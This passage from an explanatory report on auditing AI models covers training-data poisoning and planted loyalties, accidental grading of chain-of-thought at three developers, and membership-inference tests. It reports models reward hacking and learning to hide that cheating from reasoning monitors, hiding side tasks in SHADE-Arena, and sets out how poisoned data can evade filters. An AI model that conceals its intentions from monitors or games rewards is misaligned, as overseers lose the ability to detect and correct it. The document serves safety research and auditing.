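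Reading the training data was more productive. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked an AI monitor to rate how concerning each conversation was. The table shows how many of the conversations with the highest rating were poisoned.

| Share of the training data that was poisoned | Poisoned conversations among those rated most concerning |
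|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 |

These numbers are small, and the monitor had an easy task, because encouragement of political violence stands out among everyday chats. But a single such conversation in a developer's training data is enough to justify an investigation, and it also shows which politician and what kind of user are involved, which the black-box tests did not find.

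### Finding a few hundred documents among millions

Real poison could make up a far smaller share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model produces gibberish after the trigger and writes normally otherwise.

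One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in smaller experiments with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A larger training set therefore does little to dilute the poison's effect, and it makes the poison harder to find.

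For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were roughly 155 million of them. The expected number of poisoned documents in a random sample of 100,000 is then

100,000 × 250 ÷ 155,000,000 ≈ 0.16

An auditor who read that sample would have about a 15% chance of seeing even one, and would have to read about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance. Software can check all 155 million, but a filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would produce about 155,000 false alarms and at most 250 real finds.

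In *AI Integrity*, a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that an attacker can also compensate for a good filter by planting more documents. If the filter removes 99.9% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can plant 250,000. They calculate that this would be only about 0.0003% of the training data of a hypothetical 5-trillion-parameter model. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, but nobody has shown this. So many similar documents might also be easier to notice as a group.

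Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that normally follow pretraining. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. More complicated behaviour may also need more poisoned data. One of Lamerton and Roger's models learned perfectly, from fewer than a thousand examples, to answer a fixed phrase by declaring love for the politician. The narrow loyalty took the full training set of about 60,000 conversations. In that experiment, the behaviour that was harder to find by testing the model left much more evidence in the data.

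An attacker can try to make that evidence unreadable. In *subliminal learning*, a model with some trait generates data that seem unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on the data acquires it anyway. This works when both models derive from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects such data. They also cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned data escape detection even when the defender knows the attack's goal.

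Other process records can help where reading the data does not. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record which model generated each piece of artificial training data. An auditor could then see that a suspect model, or a model closely related to the one being trained, had produced part of the data, even if every sentence looked harmless. They also suggest that developers plant known malicious samples to check whether their filters still work. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

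Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests inadequate for national security purposes and recommend combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. Training data can help testers target their tests, as the advocates of outside-the-box access argued, and auditors can use odd behaviour in the model to decide what to search for among millions of documents. The recommendation is sensible, but no experiment described here tested it directly. A direct test would give teams of similar skill the same weights and give only some of them the data. Lamerton and Roger came closest by examining the same planted loyalty through queries and through the data. They found in the data what they had missed with queries, at least when a few per cent of the examples were poisoned.

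All these results concern what auditors can detect in practice. The blue team missed Cedar in the first phase but identified it in the second, from the same weights, after a rule change allowed the team to train the model. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted might likewise be detectable with a white-box test they did not try. For now, an auditor who can only send queries and does not know which politician to ask about cannot detect it in practice.

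## Written reasoning graded by mistake during training

Researchers planted the flaws in those experiments. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that a grader had accidentally seen a model's chain of thought during training and could reward or penalise it. All three companies try to avoid this. Outsiders learned of each accident because the developer disclosed it.

### Why developers keep graders away from the reasoning

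A model's chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour that is hard to spot in its actions. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers described a test during the training of what was then the company's most advanced model. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of agents writing code. It was much better than a monitor that saw only the agents' actions and outputs at catching *reward hacking*, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

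*Monitorability* is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what a model is doing and why. It is never perfect. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning is complete and accurate, but it claims that a model that needs many steps to solve a problem usually has to write them down. The model can reason about anything it leaves out only inside the network, where it cannot build long chains of steps. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

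Grading a model's reasoning can make the model harder to monitor. Suppose a grader gives a program 10 points for passing its tests and subtracts 4 points if the model's reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and cheating always passes.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 3 |
| Cheats and mentions it in its reasoning | 6 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 10 |

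This grader therefore trains the model to cheat silently. A larger penalty would not help, because a model that cheats silently never incurs it. Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating would score 10, so the scores would not favour silence. The model would still cheat, but the developer could find out by reading what it wrote.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on a model's reasoning *The Most Forbidden Technique*, because it destroys the developer's way of finding out when the model misbehaves. His post summarises the OpenAI paper's finding that models learn to hide their intentions under enough of this pressure.

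A developer's complete records can show whether a grader received the model's written reasoning by mistake, because they include the grader's code and the text it received. Determining how this affected the model would require knowing what the model would have been like otherwise, which the records cannot establish.

### Anthropic's errors

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that the reward had mistakenly taken the model's reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes were concentrated in the later parts of training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

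Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model, published that month, stated that the company did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look a particular way. By April the company had found a much larger error. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The update repeated the February statement but added a qualifier, saying that Anthropic does "not generally" train models in this way.

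The 8% came from tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. In some cases the graders given the reasoning were preference models, which predict which responses people would like. A preference model that is given the whole transcript may well score it differently if the reasoning looks bad, unlike a program that only checks the number in a spreadsheet cell.

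Anthropic thought the error could plausibly have affected how well Mythos Preview reasons out of sight or keeps secrets, but wrote, "We do not know whether this issue significantly affects Mythos Preview's reasoning."

Nothing in the February documents suggests that Anthropic then knew about the larger error, so an auditor who interviewed its staff that month might have received an honest but wrong answer. Questions from METR had also led Anthropic to correct its account of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. According to Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, estimated that reasoning had also leaked into the reward in 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the figure a lower bound and said it aimed to bring the rate below 0.1% with new controls.

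Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 show how hard it is to trace such an error in a model's behaviour. In one of them, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without raising a monitor's suspicions. Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26% of the time. Training that penalised incriminating reasoning could produce such a drop. But the system card, written before Anthropic disclosed the larger error, suggested two other possible reasons why recent models do not reliably mention side tasks: they had learned from earlier models' reasoning, and they sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in their answers to users. The test cannot distinguish between these causes.

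In another test, Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.6 hid a code in its reasoning, such as using bulleted lists to mean one thing and numbered lists another. It took 11,000 transcripts of the model solving maths problems and trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, which would have erased most such codes. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the original wording probably contained little hidden information that helped. But a model that leaves its bad intentions out of its reasoning would pass this test, and omission is the main danger when a grader penalises what it reads.

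Redwood Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the first error, and that similar mistakes with more powerful models could be fatal. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on monitorability, so these errors may not reflect the care Anthropic takes elsewhere.

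### OpenAI's scan of past training

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding training on its models' reasoning. It noted that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave, citing transcripts from o3, an older reasoning model. Redwood had also heard that OpenAI staff worked hard to prevent such training.

OpenAI later built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought. It ran the system on records of past training and found that graders, which are language models that score transcripts, had been given the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. The o3 transcripts could not have shown this because they came from a different model. Even if a newer model's transcripts openly describe misbehaviour in some tests, its reasoning may have been graded elsewhere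 in training.

OpenAI shared an early draft of its findings with Redwood, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had two main reasons to think that the accident did little harm:

- **The graders' scores.** OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that could not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the reasoning but had slightly different instructions.
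- **The models' monitorability.** A standard monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer agreed that these tests rule out a large, obvious effect, but not a small one. If two graders that cannot see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ, the comparison could easily fail to show that seeing the reasoning changes 1% of scores.

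A rare change could also matter a great deal without affecting the monitorability score. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned in its reasoning that it wanted to gain power, and that the grader gave it a lower score only in those cases. The share of all episodes in which this happened would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the multiplication.) Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning this goal while its reasoning stayed the same in every other way. A test of whether the reasoning explains the model's actions would then give the same result as before. If the model later tried to do something harmful, its reasoning would probably still reveal it. The developer would have lost an early warning that the model had a dangerous goal at all.

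OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Staff, or models that search for anomalies, may have read enough transcripts to know that such statements did not occur in as many as 0.1% of episodes, but outsiders cannot check this.

The effect also depends on how much training took place, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. The reviewer guessed that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores in the affected 1.5% of episodes, the changed scores would cover

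10,000,000,000,000 × 1.5% × 1% = 1,500,000,000 tokens

The reviewer thought even a tiny fraction of such a run could involve more training than almost all published experiments on how quickly monitorability breaks down.

In its own experiments on this question, OpenAI found that various amounts of training on the reasoning did not change several of its properties, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The reviewer found this compelling for the properties OpenAI had measured, but pointed out that training may change others at different speeds. For example, occasional mentions of bad intentions might disappear faster than a general tone of doubt.

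The reviewer therefore suggested a more informative measurement: the average difference between scores given with and without sight of the reasoning, divided by the normal spread of scores during training. If this ratio is one ten-thousandth, training on a million episodes might change the reasoning about as much as training on a hundred episodes in which the reasoning alone determined the score. This assumes that small effects add up in proportion, which the reviewer knew of no strong evidence against. OpenAI could calculate the ratio from its own records, and an auditor with the same access could check it.

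The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised about releasing the models. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had taught the models to suppress signs of dangerous goals or other worrying thoughts.

How convincing the case is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Readers who assume that the missing information supports the company will find its conclusion very reasonable, while those who count only the published evidence will find the case somewhat weaker. The reviewer judged it "absolutely not convincing" for readers who suspect that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure the public. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, so outside review improved the public account even though the reviewer did not inspect the training records.

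### Google's comparison run

Google had clearer evidence of harm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not produce any model that Google released.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compared the start and end of the run, in a passage that Vincent Cheng (2026) quoted on the forum LessWrong. Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

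A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model was cheating more, and its silent hacks had roughly quadrupled. A monitor that counted openly admitted hacks would still have shown a slight improvement, and one that counted suspicious words would have shown a large one.

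Models might mention their shortcuts less as they get better at a task, so these figures alone do not prove that the penalty caused the fall. Google therefore looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the fall in the first run, though it comes from only one comparison between small runs.

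Someone with only the finished model might have measured the 36.4% by checking its solutions for hacks. But they could not have known that the figure started at 11.2%, or that it might have stayed there without the penalty. Google needed data from the beginning of the run and a second run for comparison.

The result confirms, in a developer's own training, that this kind of accident can make a model's reasoning look better while its behaviour gets worse. It does not show that the released Claude or GPT models changed in the same way, because Google's penalty was aimed at hacking, while in the other incidents the reasoning may have had little effect on the scores some of the graders gave.

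Cheng also pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model that, for unknown reasons, is better than any current model at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. The benchmark can now show that the model has this ability, but not whether anything in its training caused the ability.

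### How many records an auditor would need to read

In some cases, testing the finished model cannot, even in principle, reveal whether a grader had access to the reasoning. If the grader received the reasoning but its code ignored it, every score would be the same as if the reasoning had been hidden. Every change to the weights would then be the same too, so training with or without that access would produce identical models. If the reasoning did affect the scores, the models may differ, but a tester with only one finished model has nothing to compare it with. On present evidence, testers cannot detect that kind of exposure in practice.

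The text that the grader received answers the question directly. An auditor can take a random sample of these inputs and check whether any of them contain the model's reasoning. If a fraction *p* of all inputs contain it, the chance that a sample of *n* inputs includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An auditor who checks a sample of 100 has a 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ chance, or more than 99.9%, of catching an error that affects 8% of inputs. The chance falls to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, if the error affects only 0.01% of inputs.

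| Share of inputs that contain the reasoning | Chance of finding it in 100 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | More than 99.9% | 36 |
| 2.7% (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at least) | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% (upper limit of Anthropic's new target) | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

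The calculation treats each episode as one grader input and assumes that the auditor samples from the whole training run and recognises the reasoning when it appears. Redwood made the same point about recognition in its article on Anthropic, where it estimated that checking 100 random inputs would probably have caught the 8% error if the checker had been told to look for exposed reasoning.

A large error should therefore be easy to find after the fact. Redwood thought that noticing it in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Prevention is harder than detection because a developer may not yet have a representative set of tasks to sample from before training starts. Redwood also guessed that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was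 responsible for checking all of them. These are all an outsider's guesses about how Anthropic works.

An auditor would have a much better chance of finding the smaller error by sampling separately from each stage of training and each type of task than by reading thousands more random inputs. The affected episodes came disproportionately from late in training, and all involved one type of request. Redwood suggested paying special attention to the end of training, where mistakes may have more influence on the final model. If the fault is in the code for a particular type of task and affects every episode of that type, reading one input of each type could be enough to find it.

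Software can check far more episodes than a person can read. Redwood proposed taking random episodes, changing only the reasoning, and scoring them again. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the reasoning must have influenced it. This test could miss a grader that receives the reasoning but changes its score only for rare statements, such as an admission of a dangerous goal. An auditor could insert such statements and check whether the score changes.

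The same records can help a little in establishing what the exposure did. In the scenario about GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of affected episodes. An auditor who read 3,000 random transcripts from the start of the affected training would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such statement, and could look up the score it received. Finding none would make that scenario unlikely, but would not rule out a rarer statement or one whose significance the auditor missed.

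All of this depends on the developer having kept the grader's inputs and handed over a complete set.

### Habits inherited from earlier models

A model can pick up reasoning habits that graders reinforced in older models, even if those graders never scored it. This can happen because developers often begin fine-tuning a new model on older models' transcripts, including their chains of thought. Opus 4.6, for example, learned from the reasoning of earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5.

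Anthropic describes training on earlier models' transcripts as the main indirect influence it knows of on how Mythos Preview's reasoning looks. The models that supplied those transcripts had learned from the transcripts of still earlier models, going back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit of leaving things out could have passed from one generation to the next, even if no grader ever saw the newest model's reasoning.

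Redwood warned that if Anthropic trains new models on transcripts from the models affected by the accidents, the new models could inherit some of the older models' concealment. It raised the same concern in its review of OpenAI's findings, because OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. A commenter on the review suspected that the source of the transcripts might not matter, because training on any tidy reasoning could teach a model that its own reasoning should look tidy.

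Training on answers alone can also affect the reasoning. If a grader penalises a model for unpleasant statements in its answers, the model may start to avoid them in its chain of thought too. Redwood suspects that this spillover has influenced Claude models more than accidental grading of their reasoning has, partly because they do not distinguish sharply between reasoning and answer and sometimes think in the answer. Redwood also considers it very plausible that inheritance and spillover matter more for OpenAI's models than the small amount of accidental grading. It therefore warned against focusing too much on whether graders can see the reasoning.

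An auditor therefore needs more than clean grader code for the newest model. The auditor would also need to know which models wrote the transcripts used in its fine-tuning, what the graders saw when those models were in training, and so on back through the generations. As a defence against poisoning, Banerjee and Aarne recommended keeping a record of which model produced each piece of artificial training data. That record would let an auditor trace this history, but it would only show where a habit could have come from. Redwood's reviewer expected that OpenAI would find it very hard to work out, years later, how training had affected the reasoning of its older models.

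## Which data a model was trained on

The origin of training data matters for more than the transcripts of older models. Authors want to know whether a developer used their books, and patients want to know whether it used their medical records. Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have tried to find out from the finished model.

The usual method is *membership inference*, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it uses, so the model should predict those examples slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on.

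### From a score to an accusation

A tester begins with a score. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the simplest score is the model's average loss over the *L* tokens of the text:

loss = −(1/*L*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, and the loss is the average, 2. A lower loss means a better prediction. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes a basic attack in which the tester chooses a threshold and flags every text with a lower loss as training data.

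A model's loss on a text also depends on how predictable the text is. The loss may be low on a routine weather report the model never trained on, and high on an unusual poem it did train on. Stronger attacks therefore compare the model's loss with that of a *reference model* that did not train on the text.

The *true-positive rate* is the share of training texts that a test flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. Someone who accuses a developer of using a particular book needs a more specific false-positive rate, which is how often the test would flag that book if the developer had left it out. Measuring this would require training many models without the book and running the test on each. If the test flagged the book for 3 models out of 300, the rate would be about 1%.

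Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model because they don't know the rest of its training data or the exact training procedure, and training even one such model costs too much. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no attack of this kind can give a court reliable evidence, because nobody can put a limit on its false-positive rate.

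They also reject the usual substitutes. Many researchers run the test on texts published after the developer stopped collecting data, which the model cannot have seen, but the model may predict these texts worse simply because they mention newer events. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have collected their source a year earlier and so used neither group.

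An author could instead compare how well the model predicts a published text and its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". If a developer then removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its data but kept Wikipedia, its model would still predict the published book better than a version about Leo Osborne, because so many other people have written about Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had trained on the book.

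Finding even one suitable text for comparison can be difficult. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) needed a public-domain novel that Meta had certainly not used to train its Llama models, but the researchers had too little information to identify one. They settled for a book from 2025, which could still quote older text that Meta had trained on.

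### How well the strongest tests work

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained with certain documents to the same model trained without them, which outsiders normally cannot do. They used OLMo 2, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the model's training data, the order of the data and many checkpoints. They repeated a late stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter version, covering 50 billion tokens. For this run, they prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. The comparison was the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions.

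The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. Training once on one document in each pair raised the average probability of its tokens by about 2% relative to the other document. The document used in training gained more in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real, but it varies too much between documents to identify many of those used in training.

| Test of documents that the model saw once | Training documents caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
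|---|---|
| No reference model (best of several scores) | At most 1.6% |
| The institute's run as the reference model | 3.8% |
| The same, adjusted for random variation within each document | 8.8% |
| The same, with a separate threshold for each type of document | 31.4% |

A test with a false-positive rate of 1% can still be wrong about most of the documents it flags, because most documents that someone might check were never in the training data. Suppose that 200 out of 100,000 documents were. The test in the second row would flag about 8 of those 200 and about 998 of the other 99,800, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong.

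Separate thresholds help mainly with short, formulaic texts. Without the adjustment for random variation, they identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Detection also improves when the model has seen a text repeatedly. The test identified about 41% of papers seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times, although these figures are rough because each rests on about 100 pairs.

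Using more reference models does not solve the problem. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 of them for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Under normal training conditions, the AUC (another name for the AUROC) stayed below 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In one experiment, 287 of the 1,000 texts with the strongest evidence of membership had not been in the training data.

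Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar ceiling in *OLMo-Detect*. They tried 18 attacks on carefully matched texts, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. When they deliberately used mismatched texts, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42. A shift that large could make a useless test look excellent, which supports Zhang and colleagues' warning about convenient comparison texts.

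Testers are better at detecting data used in fine-tuning, because the model from before fine-tuning is often public and they can use it as a reference. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, measured whether fine-tuning had raised the probability of the correct token in places where the model still predicts the wrong one. They identified 66.3% of training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best earlier method identified 17.5%. They tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

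Training on a collection is also easier to detect than training on one document, because random variation averages out. With matched comparison documents and an excellent reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. Poorly matched documents could badly distort the result. Scientific papers that the researchers had kept out of training also became about 4% more probable per token, because the model had trained on similar papers, while training on a particular paper accounted for only 2%. A publisher without matched papers might therefore conclude that a model had trained on its journals when it had trained only on other papers in the field.

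The newest method depends on the same kind of comparison. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, show how to list documents suspected of being in the training data while limiting the expected share that are listed wrongly. The guarantee requires comparable documents that the developer certainly did not use. The method also needs a small set of documents that the tester already knows were or were not used. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer could supply this information, in which case a test meant to work without the developer's records would need some of them for calibration.

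On this evidence, whether a developer used one long document once in pretraining is usually undetectable in practice.

### Recited books and planted markers

Testing can sometimes show that a model was trained on a text, because the model recites it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and recovered nearly the whole book (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of evidence because a model would almost never produce a long, distinctive text from a short prompt by chance.

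A failed extraction shows much less than a successful one. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the training texts that their attack had identified most confidently. Even for the text that was easiest to extract, a tester would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

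Even a successful extraction may not show which documents a model was trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered full books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a few cases. In the other cases, its researchers claimed only that the passages they recovered had been in the training data, since a model can learn a passage from a review that quotes it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models can complete passages word for word even after researchers have filtered those passages out of the training data. The standard filters search for matching runs of words, so they can miss altered copies.

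Authors who plan ahead can plant evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site hide a random string in the code of an article. Suppose the site generates 1,000 such strings, picks one at random and publishes only that one. It later measures a model's loss on all 1,000. If the developer did not train on the article, the site's choice has nothing to do with the model, and the published string is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With *N* possible strings, a test that accuses the developer when the published one is among the *k* lowest losses therefore has

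false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

Accusing the developer only if the string is among the lowest 10 of 1,000 keeps the rate of false accusations to at most 1%, and establishing this limit doesn't require training another model. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) uses the same comparison between a published marker and random unpublished ones.

The site has to choose the string at random, and the string must not influence anything else that people write. An author also has to plant it before the developer collects the text, so this method can't be used for books already in circulation. A developer that filters odd strings out of its data would remove it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that subtler markers, injected at a rate of 10%, were detected 73.4% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate in a model with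 7 billion parameters. At those rates, a positive result is about 73 times as likely for a model that trained on marked data as for one that did not.

### Proving that a text was left out

A developer accused of training on someone's data may want to prove that it did not. A membership test that finds nothing is poor evidence of that, because such tests miss most of the texts that developers did use.

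*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for detecting when a model was not trained on a given dataset. The tester takes a reference model that is older than the disputed dataset and trains a copy of it on the dataset, while also training the copy to imitate the suspect model. The tester then ranks the documents by how predictable they are to each of the three models. If the suspect model's ranking is closer to the original reference model's than to the trained copy's, the suspect model was probably not trained on the dataset.

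Shetty and colleagues based the method on an experiment with small models. Before one model was trained on a set of Wikipedia documents, its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the reference model's. After further training on six billion tokens that included these documents, the correlation was 0.25. The test correctly ruled out training on every dataset they tried. But it needs about 100 documents and gives one result for all of them, so it cannot show that a developer left out a particular document. It might also miss a dataset that the developer used only lightly, since a single exposure changed the model little in Banaei and colleagues' experiment.

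Thudi and colleagues found a more basic obstacle. A developer could have reached almost the same weights without a given text by substituting other examples. The weights therefore cannot prove that the text was left out, which is a fact about the training procedure.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer accused of training on a text could respond with a forged training log that omits the text. An auditor who replayed the log would get nearly the same model.

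Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Training software may add numbers in a different order each time it runs, so an auditor who replays an honest log will usually see small differences. A forger who substitutes other data in the log hopes the auditor will mistake the resulting errors for these ordinary differences.

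*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced exactly the same training step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently on saved checkpoints, and they held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. Teodora Baluta, one of the researchers, has presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes over training data.

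An exact check works only if the auditor can reproduce the computation exactly, which may require the original hardware and software. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured how much results normally vary when the same computation is repeated. Existing forgery methods often left errors several orders of magnitude larger than this, so an auditor would notice them. Better methods might exist, since in theory infinitely many batches can produce the same gradient. But a forger needs a batch of valid data, such as images whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one is computationally infeasible, even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* adds that forged batches would have to contain very unusual examples, which statistical tests could detect.

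These replies help an auditor who has the developer's logs, but not someone who has only the final weights, because every check requires the examples used in a training step and the checkpoints before and after it. Cryptographic records made during training, such as those proposed in *Training Witnesses* (2026), could also let an auditor check whether a sample was included.

No check of the arithmetic can distinguish two files that contain the same text. This mattered in a lawsuit against Anthropic.

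### What a court and an open dataset revealed

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using pirated copies of their books. In American lawsuits, each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath, and a court can enforce these demands. The authors therefore did not have to extract their books from Claude to show that Anthropic had used them. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, described how Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries and had bought and scanned printed ones. He ruled that training on books was fair use under copyright law, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

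The outcome depended on where Anthropic had obtained its files. If a pirated file and a scan of a purchased book contain the same text, training on either produces the same weights, so no test of the model can show which one was used. Scanning errors might hint at the source, but a book that the company downloaded and never used for training leaves no trace in the model. The company's records could show where it got each file, including those it never used for training.

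Litigation is a slow and narrow way to obtain such records. It covers only what the parties dispute, and much of the evidence may stay confidential. Researchers still rely on it because companies have not disclosed exactly what they trained on. *Extracting books from production language models*, for example, cites Bartz and similar cases as reasons to believe that the companies used books.

LAION-5B was a public dataset of links to more than five billion images with captions, so researchers could search it for illegal material without having to sue. LAION, a German non-profit, had published it, and developers had used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to child sexual abuse images. Using software, they had compared images with digital fingerprints of known illegal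 ones, and they confirmed more than a thousand cases. LAION took the dataset offline.

Tests of an image generator could not easily have shown that illegal images were in the training data, because a generator can produce an illegal image by combining things it learned from separate, legal ones. The Stanford researchers could check the data directly because LAION had made it public. For a closed dataset, the developer would have to run the same search itself or let an auditor do it.

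### When reading the data is not enough

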